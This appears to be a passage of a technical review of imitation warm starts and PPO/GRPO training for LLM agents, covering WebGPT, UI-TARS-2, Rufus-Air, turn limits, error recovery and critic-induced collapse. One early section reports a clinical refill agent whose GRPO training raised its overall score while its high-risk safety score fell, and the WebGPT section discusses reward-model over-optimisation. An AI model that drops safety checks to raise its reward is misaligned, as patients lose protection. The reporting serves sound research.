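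Wang and Ammanabrolu's imitation stage made only one pass over at most 100 demonstrations, so their table offers little evidence about over-training. Among their four mixes, the imitation policy that scored highest on the easy games also scored highest after PPO, but it did not score highest on the harder games.

### When PPO has little left to gain

In TextWorld, imitation learning on 80 demonstrations left PPO at most six points to gain on the easy games. High success also weakens the learning signal. If an agent succeeds on 95% of its attempts, all four attempts in a GRPO group will succeed 81% of the time, and the group then provides no learning signal. PPO's signal also weakens once its critic correctly predicts success.

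When an agent has little left to learn about its main task, reinforcement learning can start to sacrifice other behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handled requests for medication refills. The agent was taught a safety procedure during its warm start and then trained with GRPO. Higher values in the table are better.

| Stage | All cases | High-risk cases |
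|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| After imitation | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| After GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 |

Imitation made the agent ask more questions, which helped in high-risk cases but wasted effort in harmless ones. GRPO then reduced the number of questions, and the agent ended with a higher overall score than the base model but a much lower high-risk score. A version of GRPO that assigned credit more precisely kept the high-risk score at 0.205 early in training, but it later fell to 0.043. A PPO critic would not necessarily have prevented this decline, because the overall reward favoured shorter conversations.

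An imitation warm start is therefore most useful when the base model almost never succeeds on the tasks that matter, or can't reliably write valid commands. Developers can check this by sampling attempts from the base model and looking at hard and easy tasks separately. If the model already succeeds fairly often, a short imitation stage may still make training more stable, but a long one risks reducing the variety of attempts that PPO needs. If the imitation policy already succeeds on nearly every task, more PPO on the same tasks will add little, and the money is better spent on harder tasks or on demonstrations of the tasks it still fails.

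## Developers' reports on full-scale agents

Most of the PPO experiments described so far used small models in games and simulators. Companies have also published training results for agents, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, that use real websites, phones and programming tools. These tasks are more realistic, but companies building products rarely run the control experiments needed to isolate the effect of one training stage.

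### WebGPT's browsing agent

OpenAI tried the two-stage method on a web-browsing agent in 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3 to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model used text commands to search the web, follow links, scroll and save quotations. After at most 100 of these actions, it wrote an answer citing the quotations.

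For the imitation stage, people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations in the same browser. OpenAI trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. PPO started from the imitation policy, and its reward was the reward model's score at the end of each episode, minus the usual KL penalty at every token. After each full episode, OpenAI added 15 short ones in which the model only wrote a new answer from the same quotations, which roughly doubled sample efficiency.

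Nakano and colleagues compared PPO with rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of up to 64 answers from the imitation policy. With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the PPO-trained policy's answers to the imitation policy's 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation policy's 68% of the time. Combining PPO with rejection sampling added little, so OpenAI left PPO out of the versions it evaluated in full. Even without PPO, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

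Nakano and colleagues eliminated much of the PPO model's initial advantage over the imitation policy just by tuning the number of imitation epochs and the sampling temperature.

PPO also needed a lot of human labour, because its reward model depended on human comparisons of answers. A comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the same labour could have produced about 14,000 more demonstrations, more than tripling the set. On the scale of OpenAI's reward model, people prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. Doubling the demonstrations raised the imitation policy's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend continued, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.22 points, enough for people to prefer the new policy's answers to the original's about 56% of the time. That is close to PPO's 58%, though the estimate extrapolates well beyond the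 largest set OpenAI tested. Rejection sampling produced a much larger improvement from the same comparisons.

### Why best-of-64 beat PPO

Both methods optimised the same reward model, so the difference must come from how they used it. One likely reason is that making 64 attempts uses far more computation per question. The web is also unpredictable, and with many attempts the agent can visit more sites before the reward model scores what it found.

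Nakano and colleagues also suspected over-optimisation of the reward model. They had trained it mainly on answers from imitation and rejection sampling, so its scores may have been less reliable for PPO's answers. PPO also has many settings to tune, whereas rejection sampling has almost none.

PPO may have added little to rejection sampling because it lowers the policy's entropy. If the 64 attempts resemble each other, selecting the best one helps less. Both methods also rely on the same reward model, so combining them can compound its mistakes.

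#### The KL cost of choosing the best answer

Rejection sampling changes the distribution of answers too, and its distance from the imitation policy has a simple formula. Suppose that no two attempts get the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the imitation policy's attempts that score lower than a given one. For a random attempt, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ attempts, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ attempts can be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. Choosing the best therefore multiplies an attempt's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

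$$\text{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step follows because the integral equals $-1/n$. For $n = 64$, the result is $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

OpenAI stopped the 175-billion-parameter PPO run after 18 iterations, when the KL divergence from the imitation policy had reached about 12 nats per episode. This was almost four times the divergence of best-of-64 rejection sampling, but PPO produced a smaller improvement. Rejection sampling would need about 440,000 attempts per question to reach 12 nats.

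In theory, the best possible policy at a KL divergence of 12 nats should score at least as high as the best one at 3.2. PPO may have fallen short because it optimised the reward poorly, or because it raised the reward without pleasing people. Over-optimisation tends to worsen as the KL divergence grows. Rejection sampling also has an advantage that no policy can copy, because it can select the attempts in which the search engine happened to return useful pages. The preference figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

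PPO still has a practical advantage because the trained agent needs only one attempt. Best-of-64 takes 64 times as much compute per question, and it doesn't work for an agent that sends emails or places orders, because the actions taken in the 63 rejected attempts can't be undone.

Developers can avoid the extra computation at inference by fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, but this may work less well. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy, while this kind of fine-tuning on the same prompts reached 66.9%, slightly below the base model's 67.3%. Like PPO, GRPO also learns from failed attempts, but the study did not test PPO.

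### UI-TARS-2 on computers, phones and games

ByteDance applied PPO to a much larger range of tasks. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that reads screenshots and operates computers, phones and browsers by clicking and typing. The model has 230 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active at a time. For part of the imitation data, annotators watched the current model work and accepted or replaced each action it proposed. As in DAgger, these demonstrations therefore covered situations the model itself had reached.

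The reward in the PPO stage depended on the task. Scripts checked the score in games, and a language model compared answers to browsing questions with reference answers. For open-ended tasks on websites, UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether an attempt had succeeded. The table gives ByteDance's published scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Tasks | After imitation | After PPO | Change |
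|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 on real websites | 83.7 | 88.2 | +4.5 |
| OSWorld | 369 on desktop computers | 43.0 | 47.5 | +4.5 |
| AndroidWorld | 116 in phone apps | 64.6 | 73.3 | +8.7 |
| ByteDance's game collection | 15 browser games | 44.3 | 59.8 | +15.5 |

The first three rows show success rates in per cent, and the last shows the average score as a percentage of a human player's. ByteDance's figure of nearly 10.5% for the OSWorld gain is the relative increase.

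If each model tried each task once, the standard errors of the first three differences are about 2.8, 3.7 and 6.0 percentage points. No single gain reaches two standard errors, but chance alone is unlikely to produce three gains. PPO probably helped, but these benchmarks measure only roughly how much.

Scores rose on 12 games and fell on three. The score on the puzzle Infinity-Loop rose from 24% to 93% of the human score, which accounts for almost 30% of the average gain. Gem-11 fell from 84.9 to 63.9, and 2048 and Tiles-master fell slightly. ByteDance trained on games from the same pool, so most of the average gain comes from practice rather than an ability to play new games.

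#### What the imitation score already includes

The model labelled "after imitation" had already benefited from reinforcement learning. ByteDance ran several training cycles. In each one, the latest PPO-trained model produced new episodes, and ByteDance added the good ones to the demonstrations for the next imitation stage. The table therefore shows only the effect of the last round of PPO, and probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed over the whole project.

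Model merging, by contrast, could make PPO's contribution look larger than it was. ByteDance ran PPO separately for browsing, general web tasks, games and other tools, then averaged the weights of the resulting models. Some of the final gain could come from this averaging, but probably not most of it, since the merged model did about as well in each area as the best specialist model.

ByteDance also lists final scores of 50.6% on WindowsAgentArena, 45.3% on Terminal Bench and 68.7% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It gives no scores from before PPO for these benchmarks, so the results show how capable the finished agent is but not how much each stage contributed.

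#### PPO against GRPO

ByteDance chose PPO after a preliminary comparison with GRPO on browsing and general web tasks. PPO's rewards were higher throughout and varied less. ByteDance reported the comparison as training curves, without benchmark scores, and higher training rewards do not always carry over to new tasks. ByteDance had also added several techniques to PPO to keep the critic accurate over long episodes, so the result may not apply to standard PPO.

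#### Transfer to other software

Most of UI-TARS-2's web training was in browsers, so ByteDance treats the gains on OSWorld and AndroidWorld as evidence that the skills transferred to desktop and phone software. In another experiment, ByteDance trained one model to solve information-seeking tasks both through the screen alone and with additional tools such as a terminal. This model did better on screen-only tasks than a model trained only on the screen, despite having half as much practice with that interface.

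*ComputerSD* (2026), a smaller study, found less transfer. It trained two 8-billion-parameter models with GRPO on some categories of OSWorld tasks and tested them on others. EvoCUA-8B had already been trained for computer use, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was a general model. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Test tasks | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Trained categories | 40.5 | 48.2 |
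| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Held-out categories | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | WindowsAgentArena | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Trained categories | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Held-out categories | 31.6 | 30.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | WindowsAgentArena | 24.4 | 24.2 |

GRPO improved both models on the kinds of task they were trained on, but neither improved on the held-out categories. The general model got better at using Windows, though, perhaps because it still lacked basic skills. UI-TARS-2 was much larger and trained on tasks from 690 websites, so the variety of its training tasks may matter more than the choice of PPO over GRPO.

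### Staged training in 2026

Newer reports describe longer pipelines in which reinforcement learning comes late. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples from public datasets, almost half of them agent tasks. It continues with reinforcement learning on reasoning, programming and instruction-following, then three agent stages with GRPO, and ends with training against a model of human preferences.

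| Agent stage | Training tasks | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | About 2,000 | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| General tool use | About 2,000 | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Programming | About 4,000 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| Programming | About 4,000 | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | About 2,200 | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Web search | About 2,200 | Seal-0 | 48.6 | 54.0 |
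| Web search | About 2,200 | HLE-Verified | 47.7 | 51.1 |

Chang and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up", and think reinforcement learning refines abilities the model already has. The small gains in programming and search fit this view but don't establish it. The first agent scores in Amazon's stage-by-stage results come after three rounds of reinforcement learning on other skills, so they don't measure how much of the agent's ability came from supervised fine-tuning alone. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time.

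Supervised fine-tuning used millions of examples, while the three agent stages together used about 8,000 tasks. Amazon trained the programming stage only until its available computing time ran out, and each reward in that stage required an episode of tens to hundreds of commands followed by a set of software tests. The gain of 2.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified came from a short run, and longer training could increase it substantially.

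That gain had also disappeared in the final model, which scored 65.6% again. Later training may have undone it, but both the rise and the fall could also be chance. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so with one attempt per task the standard error of such a difference is about three percentage points.

Other developers divide the credit similarly. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes computer-use models with 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters. They first learn to recognise and operate controls through broad training on more than four million interaction steps, then learn to complete long workflows by imitating verified demonstrations. Finally, GRPO trains them on situations missing from the demonstrations. All three improved on desktop and web tasks over the last two stages.

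*CUA-Master* (2026) describes several rounds of imitation learning, each using more data and starting again from the same base model. Reinforcement learning follows, to "break through the capability plateau" and improve long-term decisions. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), supervised fine-tuning taught the multilingual model its response format and tool-call syntax. The developers warn that GRPO can quickly remove any such learned behavior that the rewards don't cover.

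*Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives one of the clearer before-and-after comparisons. Reinforcement learning in the last training cycle raised a 397-billion-parameter model's score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. The 0.770 is the highest point on the curve, so the difference probably overstates the gain a little.

Developers also choose the tasks for reinforcement learning according to what the supervised model can already do. NorthCUA's developers ran at least five attempts at each candidate task and kept the tasks that had both successes and failures. Amazon dropped the 31% of candidate search questions that its agent always solved and the 16% that it never solved. A stronger supervised model therefore changes both the starting point and the tasks for reinforcement learning, so the final score doesn't divide neatly into a contribution from each stage.

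### Why many developers dropped the critic

Amazon's and NorthCUA's agent stages use GRPO, and UI-TARS-2, which uses PPO, is now an exception among detailed public reports. Wei, Pu and colleagues write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. Leaving out the critic saves memory, simplifies the software, and avoids relying on value estimates that are often inaccurate.

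*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, Alibaba's programming agent. Alibaba trained it on about 800 billion tokens of additional text and more than a million supervised examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks. The reinforcement learning method builds on REINFORCE, which Alibaba chose because it needs neither a value function nor PPO's clipping.

To train ROME, Alibaba still has to assign credit among the agent's many actions. It divides each episode into chunks that each end with a tool call, and discounts the final reward for each chunk by the number of chunks that remain. With a discount of 0.9, the first of ten chunks would get 39% as much credit as the last. This method is stable and takes little compute, but it always favours later actions. An accurate critic could give more credit to an early action that decided the outcome.

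For hard tasks, ROME's trainer also starts some attempts from the middle of a successful episode and gradually moves the starting point back toward the beginning. On one task where every ordinary attempt had failed, the agent learned to complete the whole task this way. The method requires saved demonstrations and an environment that can return to an earlier state.

#### When a critic is worth its cost

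Results such as UI-TARS-2's have helped revive interest in critics. *NINJA* (2026) describes an agent that finds the parts of a program responsible for a reported problem. On SWE-Bench-Lite, the agent did better when trained with PPO than with DAPO, which has no critic, and starting from supervised fine-tuning improved the results further. NINJA's developers think the critic helped the agent learn which intermediate steps of its search were useful.

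Such comparisons usually use a single batch size, which Wei and colleagues argue can determine the winner. They compare the direction of each method's update with the direction that would raise the true expected reward fastest. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected cosine similarity between the two directions is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much updates vary from batch to batch, and $c$ is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach. A critic reduces the noise, but its errors can also lower $c$, which a larger batch can't correct.

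Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. With 128 episodes per batch, PPO's similarity is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.23. With 16,384 episodes, PPO reaches 0.79 and GRPO 0.90. The two are equal at about 3,200 episodes.

Wei and colleagues tested this account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On single-turn mathematics problems, GRPO caught up with PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024 attempts, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. PPO still led on this task at 512 episodes per batch, and the two methods tied at 2,048. GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

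The terminal experiment used only one training run per setting. The critics also had access to information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions in the mathematics experiments, which many developers can't provide for their own tasks. Both methods replaced PPO's usual clip with a rule that ignores tokens with extreme probability ratios, so the experiments compare ways of estimating advantages more than complete algorithms.

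Batch size could partly explain why some of the earlier results conflict. Wang and Ammanabrolu used batches of 256 in the TextWorld experiments where PPO did far better than GRPO, and a critic should help most when batches are small. The version of GRPO also matters. In Amazon's search stage, Chang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in whether GRPO divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Removing this division raised the held-out score by about six percentage points, more than the whole stage added on any of its three search benchmarks.

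The choice between PPO and GRPO also depends on whether training compute or episodes are scarcer. When GRPO matched PPO by using larger batches, it needed less training compute by estimate, because it doesn't train a second network, the critic. But each episode of a computer-use agent can occupy a virtual machine for many minutes. If a developer can run only a few hundred episodes per update, a good critic is more likely to be worth the extra compute.

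## What changes in behaviour after reinforcement learning

A higher success rate after reinforcement learning doesn't show whether the agent chooses better actions, recovers from bad ones more often, or solves tasks it could never solve before. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tried to separate these effects by comparing models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after multi-turn training. They mainly used GRPO, with some runs of PPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. All training started from the base model, without a separate imitation stage.

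### Counting attempts and turns

Zhu and colleagues measure success with Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may last at most $T$ turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced it as an extension of pass@k, which varies only the number of attempts. To estimate it, a researcher runs $n$ attempts with a limit of $T$ turns, counts the successes $c$, and calculates

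$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}.$$

The ratio is the probability that $K$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all failed. Suppose an agent succeeds in one of eight attempts with a limit of five turns, and in three of eight with a limit of ten.

| Turn limit | One attempt | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 93% |

Extra attempts can't always replace extra turns. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so with one search per attempt it will keep failing unless it already knows part of the answer.

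### Results with many turns and with few

Zhu and colleagues tested four tasks: FrozenLake, tool calls, database queries, and a coding task in which the agent submits a program, sees the test results and revises it. With the full number of turns, the models trained with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO all beat the base model at every number of attempts, up to 128 in the main experiments.

The lead depended heavily on the turn limit. The table shows how often, in per cent, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

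| Task | Turns allowed | Base model | After GRPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | A quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| FrozenLake | All 70 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Coding | A quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| Coding | All 10 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| Tool calls | A quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Tool calls | All 24 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Database queries | A quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
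| Database queries | All 10 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 41.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, GRPO did not outperform the base model on any task. PPO still clearly outperformed it on FrozenLake but did worse than it on coding and database queries. The reversal was larger for the 8-billion-parameter coding model. After PPO, that model scored 8 percentage points above the base model with all ten turns and 8 points below it with a quarter of them.

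A tight turn limit makes some FrozenLake and tool-call tasks impossible, but an agent can in principle solve any of the coding or database tasks in one turn. The trained models may have done worse on those tasks because their reward was the same whether they succeeded on the first turn or the tenth. Submitting a rough program and using the test results to fix it did not reduce the reward.

Zhu and colleagues tested a remedy, and the results support this explanation. The remedy varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns remained. With a quarter of the turns, it raised the smaller model's coding success after PPO from 29.5% to 36.4%, above the base model's 34.0%. With all the turns, success rose from 55.0% to 56.9%.

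### Single actions and recovery from errors

To compare individual decisions, Zhu and colleagues put the base model and the GRPO-trained model in the same state with the same history, and sampled 16 next actions from each. Half the states came from the base model's attempts and half from the trained model's. They scored a program by the share of tests it passed, and a FrozenLake move by its exact value assuming the best possible moves afterwards.

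They then repeated the comparison just after introducing an error. In the coding task, they had a smaller model alter the program so that it passed fewer tests. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the player further from the goal. All figures are percentages.

| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 46.8 | 42.8 |
| States after an injected error where it acted better | 67.3 | 65.7 |
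| Base model's success when continuing after the error | 22.9 | 38.6 |
| Trained model's success when continuing after the error | 38.5 | 51.3 |

GRPO did not improve the typical action, and average action quality was slightly lower after training. The FrozenLake result is more reliable than the programming result, because a program that passes fewer tests may still be a useful step towards a correct one.

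The stronger evidence that the trained model is especially good at recovery is that the comparison of single actions reverses in its favour after an error. Its success rates after an error are weaker evidence, because it might also finish more often from an ordinary state. The trained model had the same advantage in a test on tool calls, where the models had made the errors themselves. Given 191 histories containing a failed call, it corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time and the base model 27.2%, a gap of about three standard errors.

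This version of FrozenLake has no slipping, so the best move depends only on the current square. The base model may therefore do worse after an error because the error is in its history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it. If reinforcement learning also reduces it, that would help explain why Zhu and colleagues' trained models gained their advantage late in an episode, when the history usually contains more errors. But the injected errors may also have moved the player to squares where the trained model was already better, and Zhu and colleagues call the resulting states proxies.

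Better recovery from mistakes can greatly increase success even if the agent's first choices stay the same. Suppose a task has five steps, and the agent gets each one right the first time with probability 0.7 and repairs a mistake with probability 0.2. Its chance of completing the task is $(0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2)^5$, or 25%. If training raises the chance of repair to 0.6, success rises to 53%. If the agent is limited to five turns, it has no time for repairs, so success is 17% both before and after training.

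#### How likely the actions were before training

Zhu and colleagues also calculated how likely the base model was to take the trained model's actions in a computer terminal. The average negative log-likelihood was 12.2 nats for the trained model's actions and 10.3 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. A gap of 2 nats makes an action about seven times less likely, which is a modest difference for one command but compounds over dozens of turns.

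For whole episodes, they added up the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each reply, including its reasoning:

$$\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The sum reached about 228 for the trained model's successful episodes and 26 for the base model's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model more reliable at combining already plausible actions into a long, successful sequence.

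The value of 228 is weak evidence for this because the sum, averaged over all the trained model's episodes, is roughly the KL divergence between the two policies, which is positive after any change, useful or not. The value of 26 is more informative. The sum should be zero or negative when averaged over all the base model's episodes, so a positive value for the successful ones suggests that training made those successes more likely.

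### The dispute over new abilities

On single-turn problems, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

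For example, suppose the base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, but the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to find solutions they could already produce. They tested six algorithms, including PPO, and found small differences between them. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve. This suggests that when imitation learning is followed by PPO, new methods are more likely to come from the demonstrations.

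The base models' success seems to come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved, at least one correct answer was supported by valid reasoning.

#### Later evidence on single-turn problems

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that more questions lost all their verified solutions after training than gained a first one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to borderline problems. If correct solutions are rare, training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples a correct one.

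However, a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model initially could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at individual steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes the whole chain only 0.24% of the time and will probably fail every one of 128 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model completes the chain 17% of the time. The researchers used GRPO to train models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.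 Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the individual steps.

Other studies emphasise practice in combining steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and found that the models reused familiar calculations in arrangements not seen in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, whereas training on the skills separately helped less with combined tasks.

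*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the largest recent comparison here, tested 20 publicly released reasoning models against the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Under tight token limits, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer. With enough tokens, the trained models mainly gave correct answers more consistently. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set, after subtracting problems that the starting model solved and the trained model failed in all eight. Only 3.5% of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

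Much of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has an 88% chance of failing all 128 attempts in a test, which would make the problem look unsolvable. Raising the success rate to 50% adds no new ability by Yue and colleagues' standard, but it greatly helps a user who can run the agent only once.

### Why multi-turn tasks may differ

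Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of multi-turn interaction may explain the limit they found. An agent can correct a mistake using information it receives after the prompt, such as an error message or a search result. Errors also compound over a long episode, so a modest improvement in recovering from them can make many more tasks solvable within 128 attempts.

Wang and colleagues' explanation, that individual steps become more accurate, fits Zhu and colleagues' GRPO results less well, but the two groups used different rewards. Wang and colleagues rewarded correct single operations, whereas Zhu and colleagues' GRPO runs rewarded only the outcome of an episode. When Zhu and colleagues used GiGPO, which credits each step more precisely, single moves improved on FrozenLake but not consistently in coding. They did not test single actions after PPO, but PPO's lead on FrozenLake under a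 tight limit suggests that its critic may have improved individual moves there too.

Direct evidence that agents learn to solve new problems is still limited. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using either GRPO or imitation on the same 200 problems. They then tested the base model and both trained versions on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 at least once, the GRPO model 81 and the imitation model 73.

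The GRPO model gained five questions over the base model and lost one. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur 22% of the time. With one attempt, the GRPO model was slightly less accurate than the base model, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Its advantage over the imitation model is better supported, since it solved nine questions that the imitation model missed and failed only one that the imitation model solved.

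Imitation also made the searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the base model used an average of 40 different search sequences, the GRPO model 46 and the imitation model 15. This would leave PPO with less to explore, as with over-trained imitation policies.

### Evidence from imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested how the demonstrations limit what a model learns afterwards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, first by imitation and then with GRPO, on arithmetic problems that used unfamiliar symbols for numbers. Some demonstrations worked forwards from the first number and others backwards from the result, and each direction suited one of two types of problem.

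After GRPO on longer problems, models previously trained on both forward and backward solutions reached at least 95% accuracy, because they learned which method to use. Models trained on only forward solutions levelled off at about 60%, and those trained on only backward solutions at about 50%. GRPO also made the existing methods more accurate, but the researchers saw no new method appear. An agent trained only on flawless demonstrations might likewise have little recovery behaviour for reinforcement learning to strengthen, unless the base model already had some.

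The most comparable analysis of imitation plus PPO is a robot study by Liu and colleagues, which compared a policy trained on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO to one trained by imitation alone on 16,000. The two did about equally well in familiar conditions, but the PPO policy did 42.6% better, in relative terms, with unfamiliar objects and tables. Its advantage was clearest when the robot or the objects started in new positions, or when an object moved during the task. It had no clear advantage with visual changes such as new textures.

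In the recorded examples, the PPO-trained robot recovered from failed grasps and adjusted when an object moved. The imitation-trained robot continued without adjusting, probably because its demonstrations contained no such events. During training, the PPO policy also covered a wider area and tried more gripper angles. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding about recovery, but the examples are only illustrations, and the study did not compare the same policy before and after PPO.

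PPO may also be restoring abilities that the imitation stage damaged. The gains on changed tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* came from models that had already been trained by imitation. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) argues that such models had lost some of their ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and that reinforcement learning mainly restored it. This recovery happened only when reinforcement learning started from a certain range of imitation checkpoints.

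Agents can also learn to recover without PPO. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 serious mistakes from ALFWorld eight times each and let the agent continue from there. The base model completed the task in 48 of the 576 replays. It completed 117 after standard on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's guidance on its own attempts, and 419 after a version designed to teach recovery. Replaying the same mistakes with an imitation policy before and after PPO would directly measure how much PPO improves recovery.

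## Why PPO runs on multi-step tasks collapse

PPO can also make an agent much worse. Performance falls within the first few updates in some runs, and after hundreds of steps of steady improvement in others. The critic often causes early collapses, although demonstrations from the wrong environment can cause them too. Late collapses are harder to explain because the policy, the critic and the data have all changed by then.

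### Starting PPO with an untrained critic

When PPO begins, the imitation policy can already do part of the task, but the critic has had no training on it. The critic's output layer usually starts with random weights, so its first predictions are arbitrary. Suppose a three-turn episode succeeds and earns a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 1.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
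| Untrained critic's prediction | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 1$ | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0.9$ | −0.55 | 1.28 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ | −1.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The first action's advantage is negative for every $\lambda$, so PPO makes that action less likely even though the episode succeeded. With $\lambda = 1$, such errors average out over enough episodes, because the critic's prediction comes before the model chooses its action. With a lower $\lambda$ they don't, because the advantage also depends on the critic's prediction after the action. These updates can do more harm to an imitation policy than to a random one, because the imitation policy can lose skills that took many demonstrations to teach.

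In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Android phone tasks. The model could already operate apps from screenshots, but its policy collapsed immediately when the critic was randomly initialised. Total rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, and a random critic can predict values outside that range.

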